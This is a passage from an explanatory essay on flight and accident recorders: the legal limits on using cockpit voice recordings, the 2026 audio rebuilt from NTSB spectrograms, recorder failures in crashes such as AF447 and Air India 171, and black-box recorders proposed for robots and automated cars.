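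The union supported the proposal on the conditions that only investigators use the data and that the rule expressly prohibit using it for discipline. The union said it was increasingly concerned that people were misusing recordings made for accident investigation. The final rule of August 1970 contained no such prohibition. In it, the FAA promised only to consider the union's request together with the 1968 petition.

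That rule also required airlines to keep the basic readings for at least 25 hours of operation, so a recorder would normally hold data from several uneventful flights. Warren had expected a short, self-erasing loop to reassure crews, but a 25-hour loop could not.

Courts also had a claim to the recordings, because judges expect to see all the relevant evidence in a case. Sear cites a 1975 judgment by Justice Mason on this point, in a suit that TAA's governing commission brought against the Australian government and Canadian Pacific Airlines. That year the federation reached what Sear calls a "gentleman's agreement" about the use of voice recordings, but an informal agreement could not stop police with a warrant from taking them.

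### The 1983 seizure and the law that followed

On 13 February 1983 a passenger on a TAA Airbus from Perth to Melbourne told a flight attendant that he had a bomb in a box. According to the Aviation Safety Network, he demanded to go to Adelaide, but Sear says he wanted to go to the site of the Franklin River dam, a hydroelectric project in Tasmania that drew national protests.

The Victorian police asked for the voice recorder so they could analyse the voices and prove the hijacker had been in the cockpit. TAA's flight operations manager refused to hand it over, so the police seized it under a search warrant. This was very close to the use Warren first had in mind for a cockpit recorder, which he thought of when he imagined a hijacking.

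The pilots objected even though the police wanted the recording as evidence against the hijacker. The federation passed a directive that allowed its president, if anyone managed to read the tape, to tell every pilot in Australia to switch off the voice recorder. The police could not decode the tape, and the Department of Aviation told its accident investigators not to transcribe it, so the federation never had to carry out the threat. This is the union's account, since Sear's source is a letter that one of the federation's vice-presidents wrote to the international pilots' federation a month later.

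The pilots were probably worried that letting police seize a recording to convict a hijacker would set a precedent for seizing one to prosecute a captain.

Parliament amended the Air Navigation Act in 1984 to turn the 1975 agreement into law. Prosecutors could no longer use a voice recording in any criminal case against a crew member, and employers could not use one to discipline staff. By 1995 a recording could be used in court only under a court order, in a civil case that was not against a member of the flight crew.

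### New Zealand's disputes

New Zealand pilots made a similar threat in 1985. A woman had hurt her back in turbulence over Christchurch, and an American court considering her claim asked for the flight tape. The pilots said they would disconnect all flight recorders if the court received it, according to Papers Past's *Pilots object to tapes being released*, a newspaper report from that September. As a compromise, their spokesman proposed that an American accident investigator receive the data and interpret it for the court.

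A more serious dispute followed a crash near Palmerston North in 1995. An airliner hit a ridge in poor weather while the captain was flying the approach and the co-pilot was trying to fix a fault in the undercarriage. The police charged a pilot with manslaughter and intended to rely partly on the voice recording, FlightGlobal reported. The international pilots' federation objected to their use of the tape, though it did not dispute their right to prosecute a pilot they reasonably suspected of gross or criminal negligence.

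The case shows why it is difficult to separate safety investigation from blame. An investigator would want to hear how the crew divided their attention between the approach and the undercarriage, and so would a jury deciding whether a pilot was negligent.

In September 1999 New Zealand's parliament voted to bar the government from using certain data gathered in accident investigations. Duane Woerth, president of the American pilots' union, described the vote as a protection against self-incrimination (Scoop, *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move*, 1999).

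### The international standard

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the standards that countries follow when they investigate accidents, and its paragraph 5.12 limits the use of investigation records for other purposes. South Africa has a similar rule, which appears in acts.co.za's *Protection of accident and incident investigation records* (2011). Under that rule, nobody may have a cockpit voice or image recording for any purpose except investigation, unless a court decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to that investigation or future ones.

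A judge applying this test has to weigh the value of a recording to a particular case against the possibility that disclosing it will make pilots elsewhere less willing to be recorded, which is much harder to estimate.

The annex also requires investigators to co-ordinate with judicial authorities. Under a note to paragraph 5.10, a judicial official may carry the recordings to the laboratory that reads them and so keep custody throughout. In *Protection of Cockpit Voice Recordings* (2004), a paper for an assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Australia pointed out that this seemed to allow for judicial use outside the limits of 5.12. It asked for a review to clarify when anyone other than a "no-blame" investigator could have access.

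### National rules

Australia's own limits are among the more detailed. The Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003 covers a recording made at the time of an accident or serious incident that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is investigating. It is an offence for anyone to copy or disclose the recording without permission under the Act, and freedom of information law does not apply to it. The paper for ICAO sets out the main rules:

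- Prosecutors cannot use the recording against crew members, and employers cannot use it to discipline staff.
- In a civil case, the head of the ATSB must first certify that disclosure is unlikely to interfere with any current or future investigation. The court then weighs the public interest. The paper expected certificates to be rare.
- A coroner can obtain the recording on request if the head of the ATSB believes this will not harm the investigation. The information remains confidential.
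- The ATSB can publish whatever it needs to explain an accident, normally in its report.

According to its contents list in the Federal Register of Legislation (2003), the Act leaves the powers of Parliament and royal commissions unaffected.

Part IIIB of the Civil Aviation Act applies instead when the ATSB is not investigating. The version the ATSB published sets a penalty of two years in prison for unlawful disclosure, but allows disclosure to investigate an offence or to prosecute someone who is not a crew member. The police could therefore probably use a tape like the one they seized in 1983. Prosecutors can also use a recording to prosecute a pilot for serious crimes outside the pilot's duties, such as drug running or terrorism.

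The secrecy rules unintentionally discouraged checks that the recorders worked. Until July 2009, Australian law could be read as forbidding a mechanic to copy or disclose a recording for that purpose. Parliament then added an exception for testing, according to the ATSB. Early voice recorders had often failed, so discouraging these checks was a safety problem.

In Britain, airlines may make some use of cockpit audio themselves. Under the aviation regulator's guidance, UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(1) Handling of flight recorder recordings*, they should set a date for destroying recordings and involve crew representatives in assessing them. Any training that follows should be constructive and non-punitive, but an airline can go further in cases of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. The ICAO paper's summary of Australia's ban on disciplinary use includes no such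 exception.

American law allows the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, to publish a transcript of a cockpit recording but not the sound. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines flight 1141. Shortly before take-off, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and said they wanted it on the recorder "in case we crash". The aircraft crashed moments later because the pilots had not set the wing flaps and slats properly. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then prohibited such releases.

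### The audio rebuilt in May 2026

For decades, the NTSB could keep cockpit sound private by withholding the recordings. This stopped being enough in May 2026, when members of the public rebuilt cockpit audio from images the NTSB had published.

The recording came from UPS flight 2976, which crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 after an engine separated from the wing during take-off. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Investigators heard a high-pitched ringing on the recording that began just after the pilots raised the nose, and they could not identify it. They made spectrograms, which are images that plot a sound's pitch against time and show its loudness by brightness or colour. During a two-day hearing in May, the NTSB published a file of this analysis with the transcript and thousands of pages of other evidence, The Seattle Medium reported.

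A spectrogram contains much of the information in the original sound. Each vertical slice shows the strength of every pitch during a fraction of a second, so a program can generate tones of those strengths and join the slices together. The picture normally leaves out phase, the exact position of each wave in its cycle. Software can estimate the phase by looking for values that make neighbouring slices fit together, which produces an approximation of the original sound.

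Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, suggested online that this was possible. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He told the radio station that someone could have written the program by hand, but it would have taken much longer. He did not publish his audio, but other people published theirs.

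The NTSB responded by closing its public files on all its investigations, thousands of them. In a notice titled *Docket Status*, it explained that it needed to examine the scope of the problem. By 30 May it had restored most of the files, including those on the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review and it had still not identified the ringing sound.

The aviation journalist Meg Godlewski reported that the reconstructions broke the federal ban, but it is less clear how a ban on releasing recordings applies to someone who had only a picture. Laws written for a particular device often leave such gaps. In a case summarised by the District Court of New Zealand (2019), prosecutors wanted to use film from a camera temporarily mounted in a cockpit. They argued that the camera was not a flight recorder and that the film was closer to a witness's own recording. The judge noted that the Act did not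 define a cockpit voice recording.

The NTSB can withhold spectrograms in future, but it would also be withholding evidence that outside engineers could use to check its work.

### Arguments for and against protection

Pilots' unions, and governments such as Australia's, argue that the recordings would not be useful without these limits, because crews can switch recorders off or say less in front of them. Similarly, an AI company that expected its logs to be used in court might keep fewer of them.

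There is good evidence that pilots might have switched the recorders off. Within three years, unions in two countries threatened to do so. A national shutdown could have deprived investigators of every cockpit recording until the dispute ended, which seems a lot to lose for one prosecution or one injury claim.

The evidence that pilots would say less is weaker. Australia told ICAO that incidents abroad had "clearly demonstrated" that misuse can inhibit the flow of safety information, but its paper gave no examples. Before the American ban existed, the Delta crew knew about the recorder, joked about it and kept talking. This is only one crew, and it is hard to find evidence of what other pilots chose not to say.

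Even with legal protection, pilots have not agreed to every kind of recording. AusALPA (2015), an Australian pilots' association, wrote that it had great faith in Australian law but still opposed cockpit cameras, partly because Australian airlines fly to countries where journalists misuse voice recordings and courts impound them for criminal investigations.

The case against protecting a recording is strongest when the recording concerns someone other than the crew. The threat to switch off every recorder in Australia because the police wanted a hijacker's voice was out of proportion, and the present Australian exceptions largely reflect this. It is harder to decide whether to protect the recording when crew members are accused of negligence. A court without the recording may convict or acquit on worse evidence, but a pilot who expects a jury to hear it has a reason to keep quiet. Investigators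 can usually publish what they learn from the recording, so barring it from a trial does not have to hide the cause of the accident.

The limits disadvantage injured passengers and bereaved families, who in Australia may have to sue without the recording, although a coroner may hear it and use it to establish how their relatives died. Many families, though, would not want strangers to hear their relatives' last moments. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cited respect for victims and their families as one reason for the American ban, and called the posts using the rebuilt audio "disgusting".

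New Zealand's proposed 1985 compromise would give a court the information without the tape, but the court would then depend on an expert's interpretation. A transcript has a similar weakness because it leaves out tone of voice. Manley thought the NTSB should not have published the spectrograms, but he said the UPS pilots sounded much calmer and more professional in the rebuilt audio than they seemed in the transcript.

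## What flight recorders keep today and when they have failed investigators

An airliner built today carries a digital data recorder and a digital voice recorder, or a single unit that does both jobs. Solid-state recorders, which store everything in memory chips, became practical around 1990. They have no foil, wire or reels to tear, tangle or jam, and most failures since then have had other causes. Some recorders ran for so long that they overwrote what investigators needed, some stopped too early, and some were never found. In one recent case the recording survived, but people still disagree about what it means.

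### What a current recorder stores and withstands

The American rule of 1957 required recorders to keep five measurements. American rules now require at least 88 on large airliners, up from 29 before 2002, and a Boeing 787 records more than a thousand. The measurements include the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces those controls move. The recorder takes most measurements between once and several times a second and keeps at least the last 25 hours. At 1,024 readings a second, a common rate, 25 hours of data fills only about 140 megabytes.

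The voice recorder stores four channels, one of them from a microphone on the overhead panel between the pilots. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators use much more than the recorded speech. They can work out engine speed, identify system failures and establish when events happened from engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches and levers.

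Only the memory chips have to survive a crash. Manufacturers pack them in steel or titanium with insulation inside, and the electronics that feed them can burn, much as ARL put only the wire deck in its fireproof box. The main standard, written by the European body EUROCAE, requires the memory to remain readable after each of these tests:

- a shock of 3,400 g lasting 6.5 milliseconds
- a 500-pound weight dropped from 10 feet onto a steel pin a quarter of an inch wide
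- a crushing load of 5,000 pounds for five minutes in each direction
- an hour in a flame at 1,100°C, and separately ten hours at 260°C, which represents a smouldering fire
- the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres, and 30 days in sea water

The first American shock test was equivalent to a sudden stop from at most 40 kilometres an hour. The present test is equivalent to a stop from at most 780, or about 500 if the force rises and falls smoothly. That is in the range of speeds at which airliners crash.

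Each recorder has a beacon that emits ultrasonic pings once it gets wet. Older beacons ping for 30 days and newer ones for 90. Most aircraft carry their recorders in the tail, which usually hits the ground last. The 787 has two combined recorders, one in the tail and one near the nose.

### Recordings lost to overwriting

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space of an unused emergency exit. The crew landed safely and nobody died. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the voice recorder kept running on the ground and had recorded over the entire flight by the time anyone stopped it.

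Without the recording, NTSB investigators lost the best evidence of how the crew communicated in a cockpit that had suddenly become very loud. They found that the plug came off because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place, which the recording would not have shown. Evidence was also missing at the factory, where Boeing could not produce a record of the work on the plug and its security cameras had already recorded over the footage from the previous September.

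Voice recorders are more likely to preserve the audio of a disaster than of a lesser event. A disaster usually cuts the electrical power, which stops the recorder. After a lesser event the power stays on, and the recorder records over the audio unless somebody pulls a circuit breaker in time. The automatic stop in Warren's 1954 proposal would not have prevented this, because a normal landing and taxi would not trigger a crash sensor.

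*A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that in October 2018 the NTSB listed 34 accidents and incidents in which relevant recordings were lost to investigators. In 17 cases the aircraft or its recorder stayed in use after the event. The earliest involved a FedEx cargo aircraft that had a flight control fault on its approach to Subic Bay, in the Philippines, in June 2002. Its recorder kept running for at least 90 minutes, until the captain returned to the aircraft and told mechanics to pull the circuit breaker.

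After that case the FAA advised airlines to add the breaker to their checklists. The NTSB still investigated 14 more such losses between 2003 and 2018, and at least another 14 by January 2024. A checklist works only if the crew knows that something serious has happened. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to about 100 feet, flying over airliners that were waiting to depart. The crew climbed away and landed normally on the second attempt. Investigators heard about it 46 hours later, after the recording had been overwritten.

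In the other 17 cases, the flight continued long enough after the event to erase the recording of it. Eleven of these involved turbulence. In 2017, 56 percent of American flights lasted more than two hours, so a crew that hit turbulence early in a flight could often save the recording only by landing.

The NTSB found Northwest Airlines flight 188 the most notable case. In October 2009 its pilots flew past their destination, Minneapolis, and did not use the radio for 77 minutes, later saying they had been distracted. The aircraft flew for 131 minutes after they realised where they were, and its voice recorder kept only the last 30. Investigators could not establish how the distraction began or why it lasted so long. On these figures, even a two-hour recorder would have missed the end of the distraction by about ten minutes.

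### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The 1964 American rule required 30 minutes of sound because a loop of tape could reasonably hold that much. Two-hour solid-state recorders appeared in the 1990s, and the FAA made two hours the minimum in 2008. By then memory was cheap enough for much longer recordings. In 2016 ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms built from 2021, and the European Union set the same date and weight.

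In 2018 the NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new American aircraft, and on existing ones by 2024. The FAA did not publish a proposal until December 2023, a month before the Alaska Airlines accident, and the proposal covered only new aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, pointed out that aircraft already in service could fly for decades. In May 2024 Congress passed a law that covered existing aircraft too.

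The FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. Together with the law, it sets four dates, which the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators of August 2026, lists:

| Aircraft | Date for a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and other large transport types with 30 or more seats, built from 16 May 2025 | Already in force |
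| Aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with 29 seats or fewer, built from 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, built from 2 February 2029 | 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | 16 May 2030 |

The FAA estimated that fitting a new aircraft with a 25-hour recorder instead of a two-hour one costs at most $5,209 more, or about $70 million nationwide over 20 years after discounting. Replacing the recorders in 23,273 existing aircraft, at $25,000 each, would cost $582 million by its estimate, and this was one of its reasons for leaving those aircraft out of its own rule.

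The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft, while L3Harris, which makes recorders, counted 8,243. At the same price per aircraft, the total would be $338 million by the NTSB's count and $206 million by L3Harris's. L3Harris had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but the NTSB did not. The law applies to fewer aircraft than the FAA had priced, so the actual cost will probably be well below $582 million.

Manufacturers of business jets argued that their aircraft usually make short flights and do not need a 25-hour recording. The FAA replied that it had seen cases in which something happened on the first flight of the day and the aircraft made several more before anyone reported it. The recording has to last until somebody stops the recorder, however short each flight is, so even 25 hours will not always be enough. The NTSB had already found cases in which an aircraft operated for more than 25 hours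 before anyone knew there was anything to investigate, and a busy Airbus could operate for nearly that long in the 46 hours after the San Francisco incident.

Pilots objected, as they had in the 1960s. Of 114 submissions on the proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Several unions feared that recordings would be released without authorisation, and the Teamsters, who represent some pilots, expected crews to censor themselves. Others noted that a 25-hour recorder would also capture earlier, unrelated flights, so investigating one crew would expose another to scrutiny.

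The FAA answered that its rules forbid it to use recordings of any length to fine pilots or take away their licences. But it also wrote that once it returns a recorder to the airline, it has no control over what the airline does with the contents, and that pilots should raise such concerns with the operators. The pilots had worried about their employers as well as the regulator, so this leaves a large part of their objection unanswered.

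### Loss of electrical power

Flight recorders can fail investigators by stopping before a crash. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan, in South Korea, overran the runway and hit a concrete-filled embankment that held a landing aid. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. According to the South Korean investigators' preliminary report, both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, six seconds before the crew declared an emergency and reported a bird strike. The aircraft hit the embankment about four minutes later, at 09:02:57.

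The missing four minutes and seven seconds cover nearly everything the investigators most wanted to know. In that time the crew abandoned the approach, turned back, and landed in the opposite direction with the wheels up. Investigators had video of the landing, the radio calls, and duck feathers and blood from both engines, but they had to infer from the wreckage what the pilots had done with the controls and why.

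Both recorders on this type depend on the aircraft's main electrical supply, so a loss of both engine generators would explain why they stopped together. Since 2010, new American airliners have needed a separate power source that keeps the voice recorder and the cockpit microphone working for ten minutes. The Jeju aircraft dated from 2009, before this requirement began. Ten minutes of backup power would have covered the gap in the voice recording but not the gap in the data, because the rule does not require backup power for the data recorder or its sensors. ARL's 1962 prototype had a battery that kept both running.

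### Recorders found late or never

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, fell into the Atlantic between Rio de Janeiro and Paris on 1 June 2009. Ships listened for the recorders' beacons for a month and heard nothing. Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011 at a depth of about 3,900 metres, and in early May a remotely operated vehicle brought up both memory units. Engineers could still read them after 23 months in the sea, although the standard requires them to survive only 30 days.

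Before that, investigators had 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite in its last minutes. These suggested that the airspeed measurements disagreed, probably because ice had blocked the probes outside the aircraft. But other A330s had had the same problem and flown on safely. The recorders showed that after the autopilot disconnected, one pilot pulled the nose up and kept making nose-up inputs until the aircraft stalled. It fell for more than three minutes while a stall warning sounded repeatedly, and nobody in the cockpit identified the stall aloud. The French investigators published these findings in their final report of July 2012, and could hardly have reached them from wreckage.

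Malaysia Airlines flight 370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, disappeared on 8 March 2014. Its transponder stopped transmitting, and it turned back from its route to Beijing. Hourly exchanges with a satellite indicate that it flew on for about seven hours, probably to the southern Indian Ocean. Searchers have recovered pieces of the aircraft from beaches, but not the recorders. The Malaysian investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine the cause.

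Finding the voice recorder might not settle what happened. It held two hours of sound, so if it ran until the end, it would have recorded over the turn with about five hours of flight left. The data recorder would still have data from the whole flight. A 25-hour voice recorder would have kept the sound from the turn, but investigators would still have to find it.

Both losses prompted calls for aircraft to transmit their data during the flight. Sending 1,024 readings a second takes only about 12 kilobits a second, so the quantity of data is not much of an obstacle. The objections are the cost of transmitting constantly from every aircraft and, for speech, the privacy of crews whose words would be stored on the ground. It would be cheaper to transmit only when the aircraft does something unusual, which would have worked well for Air France 447 because it was in trouble for more than four minutes.

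It might not have worked for Malaysia 370, whose normal communications stopped early, possibly because someone switched them off. ICAO's newer standards therefore call for new large airliners to report their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress. For entirely new designs, they also call for a way to recover the recorder data quickly, either by transmitting it or by using a recorder that separates from the aircraft and floats, much like the Canadian housing of the 1950s.

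### Break-ups that left only a noise

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103, a Boeing 747, over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground. Searchers soon found both recorders in readable condition. The flight data showed a normal flight until the recording stopped. The voice recorder captured the crew's routine work and then a loud sound lasting less than a fifth of a second.

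A recorder would have captured almost the same thing off Elba in 1954. British investigators could use the recording to rule out a struggle with the controls or a developing fault that the crew had noticed, but they could not tell from it whether the noise came from a bomb or from structural failure. They established that it was a bomb from damaged metal and from pieces of a luggage container marked by an explosion, and their 1990 report recommended research into recorders that could capture the pressure pulses of a blast.

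The event was over before the recorder could take more than a reading or two from each instrument, and the break-up cut the recorder off from the microphones and sensors. A longer recording or a tougher box would not help. The wreckage is still the main evidence for such an accident, as it was at Farnborough.

### Air India 171 and the meaning of a clear recording

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. The recorder in the tail was too badly damaged to read by normal means. The one near the nose, which had its own power supply, survived and yielded about 49 hours of data and two hours of sound.

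India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. The data showed that both fuel control switches, which sit between the pilots, moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, cutting off fuel to both engines. Ten to fourteen seconds later the switches were back at "run", and the engines had begun to restart when the aircraft hit the buildings. TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing* quotes the report as saying that, on the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not.

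The AAIB paraphrased this exchange without identifying the speakers, and people have since drawn opposite conclusions from it. *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025*, on the safety reference site SKYbrary, treats the voice evidence as confirming that one of the pilots cut off the fuel. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) takes the denial as a sign that the cutoff may have been unintentional.

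Neither conclusion follows from the published words. The question shows that one pilot noticed the cutoff and believed the other had caused it. The pilot who denied it could have moved the switches deliberately, moved them without realising, or not touched them. A data recorder stores the state of a switch as reported by the aircraft's circuits, but not who moved it.

The one-second gap, which suggests a hand moving from one switch to the next, is also imprecise. If the recorder read each switch once a second, a common rate for on-off readings, the true gap could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds.

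On 30 November 2026 the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to examine a January 2022 electrical fire on the aircraft, according to The New Indian Express' *Ahmedabad plane crash probe* (2026), though it did not claim that the fire had caused the crash. An electrical explanation would have to account for both switches appearing to move, one after the other, and then appearing to move back. In August, the German news site aero.de had reported in *Indien* (2026) that India's investigators were moving away from the idea that the switches had malfunctioned.

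The rest of the recording might help, but only investigators can hear it. According to Saxena's *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC* (2026), the AAIB told India's Supreme Court that the law absolutely prohibits it from giving cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public. The court was hearing petitions for an independent investigation, including one from the father of a pilot who died. On 18 November the government told the judges that the inquiry was nearly finished. By the start of December it had not set a date for the final report, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

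Investigators at Ahmedabad had the voices that were missing at Staines, and the public part of them has not settled the question.

### Cockpit cameras

A camera covering the fuel switches would probably have settled it. The NTSB recommended crash-protected image recorders for cockpits in 2000. French investigators asked for them after the Air France crash, because the data recorder had not stored the airspeed shown on the right-hand pilot's instruments and they had to reconstruct part of what the crew saw. A month after the Ahmedabad crash, Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade association IATA, said there was a strong case for cockpit video. American and European rules still do not require cockpit video on airliners.

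Pilots' unions are the main opponents of cockpit cameras. They object for the same reasons they gave for limiting the use of voice recordings, and they have a recent example of failed protection in the audio that members of the public rebuilt in May 2026. ICAO's standards suggest a compromise in which the camera's view leaves out the heads and shoulders of the seated crew. Investigators could still see a hand on a switch, which is the evidence they lacked at Staines and Ahmedabad, but they would lose gaze and expression, which might matter in a case like Air France 447. Employers could still use the pictures for discipline, so the legal limits on using recordings would have to cover the pictures too.

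### Looking for hazards in routine data

The supporters of the 1957 rule had expected recordings to improve daily operations as well as investigations. Airlines now use recordings for daily operations through flight data monitoring. Many aircraft carry a second, unprotected recorder that stores much the same readings in a form that is easy to remove or transmit. Software checks every flight against set limits, such as limits on speed or rate of descent during an approach, and flags any that exceed them. Analysts then look for patterns across thousands of flights, such as an airport where many crews descend too steeply.

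Since 2005 ICAO has required airlines to run such a programme for aircraft over 27,000 kilograms. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA has promised not to use the data to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines normally remove the crew's names, and often only a trusted pilot, chosen with the union, can find out who was flying and talk to them. Pilots have accepted daily monitoring of their flying on these terms but opposed much rarer uses of their voice recordings, which suggests that they care at least as much about who sees a record as about how much it contains.

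Flight data can prevent an accident only if somebody acts on them in time. In the year before flight 447, Air France aircraft had lost airspeed readings in cruise several times, and the airline had decided to replace the airspeed probes. The first new probes arrived only days before the crash, and the lost aircraft had not received them.

In the clearest case of a missed opportunity, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 and burned, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had tried to take off with the flight controls locked, which a routine check of the controls would have revealed. Using data from the jet's unprotected recorder, NTSB investigators found that the same crew had skipped the full check before 98 percent of their previous 175 take-offs. Anyone who had analysed the data before the crash could have seen the pattern.

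## Recorders for robots and automated cars, 2017–2025

The recorders at Staines and Ahmedabad left investigators unsure what a person in the cockpit had done, and why. A machine that makes its own decisions can store some of that information by logging each decision as it makes it. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state.

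The researchers called the box "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without a recorder. The box itself makes no moral judgements. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that it also store the successive states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks its actions against moral rules. An investigator could then discover "exactly why" the robot had decided wrongly. This is plausible if the decision came from rules that a person wrote. If it came from a neural network, the internal state is a very long list of numbers, and an investigator who has them all may still not know what they mean.

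### What a robot would log

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what the box would store for Pepper, a robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors that is sold for work with the public. The box would keep samples of camera images and sound, touches on the screen, and the robot's speech, battery level, network connection and position in the room. It would also keep the commands sent to the motors and the positions the joints reached, so an investigator could tell a bad decision from a jammed arm. Ideally, it would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript, to show whether the robot had misheard.

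Two years later the project published a specification, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), for a recorder that writes numbered records in a loop, overwriting the oldest. By default it stores motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, as often as Warren's Mk 1 read each instrument. It stores camera images perhaps every ten seconds, and users' commands whenever they occur. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The researchers also hoped that a robot could use the log to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they conceded in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule.

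The specification has an optional field for the robot's decisions. In the worked example, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the recorder stores a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected", though the reason can be blank. Everything else in an operational record is also optional, except timestamps, the record's size and a checksum. Some freedom is unavoidable because robots have different sensors, but a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that stored no decisions.

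The checksum is a number calculated from the record's contents, and the draft calls for a simple, non-cryptographic kind. It would reveal accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

The researchers wanted a law requiring the logs, and they wanted accident investigators to read them. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* extends the proposed law to "all robots (and some AIs)". The researchers were less clear about what else people could use the logs for. The 2017 paper calls the box essential to establishing accountability and responsibility, while the 2020 paper points to aviation's practice of keeping safety investigation separate from blame as an example.

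Pilots objected to recordings because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. A robot faces neither risk, but its manufacturer may be sued, and the people around it have privacy to protect. A care robot's recorder would store sound and pictures from somebody's home, and the robot's owner may be frail and may never have thought about who could see the recordings.

### The staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the project that developed the recorder, tested it in three mock accidents. In July 2022 five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper robot in Bristol, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. The June 2023 scenario involved a girl who had become attached to a robotic dog before a software virus changed its behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons the team did not act out the harm to the girl, but investigators found the cause from the log and witnesses.

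The third test, in February 2024, exposed more problems. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker in a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. Paul argues with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, against advice, and a box falls on his face. The recorder took 12 readings every second. Two investigators who did not know the scenario inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log.

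They were confident about the second accident. Every reading had gone to zero when the box fell, which indicated that the suit had lost power. The team had disconnected it on purpose, while Paul was not moving a box. They were much less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log contained no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had kept the recorder from capturing muscle sensor data.

The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but acknowledges in its conclusions that a faulty recorder could also have produced them. It therefore recommends a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. Car regulators had already dealt with a similar problem. The European text on crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, requires the recorder to note when a sensor has failed.

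The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it. In hindsight, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

These trials are modest evidence that the recorder is useful. Each was a single case, and the team that designed the recorder also designed the accidents, so the causes may have been unusually easy to find in the data. The difficulties are more informative because nobody planned them.

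### Crash recorders in cars

Cars have carried crash recorders for much longer. American rules specify what an event data recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, as nearly all do, but they do not require one. The recorder constantly overwrites a few seconds of readings in temporary memory, and saves them if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires.

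Under the original rule, a car's event data recorder saved the car's speed, accelerator use and brake use twice a second for the last five seconds before the crash. At 100 km/h a car travels about 14 metres between readings and 140 metres in five seconds. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, extended the requirement for future cars to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

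The trigger works better for collisions between vehicles than for collisions with people. When an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1 km/h, far below the threshold. Unless the driver's braking or an airbag triggers the recorder, it may save no data.

### The United Nations log of who was driving

Crash recorders are designed on the assumption that the driver was in control. That is not always true of the cars covered by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in force since January of that year. The regulation applies to automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods without commands from the driver. At first it allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

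Such a car must have a second recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. Instead of taking readings at fixed intervals, it makes an entry when something relevant to control of the car happens:

- The driver switches the system on, or it switches off, for example because the driver has taken the wheel.
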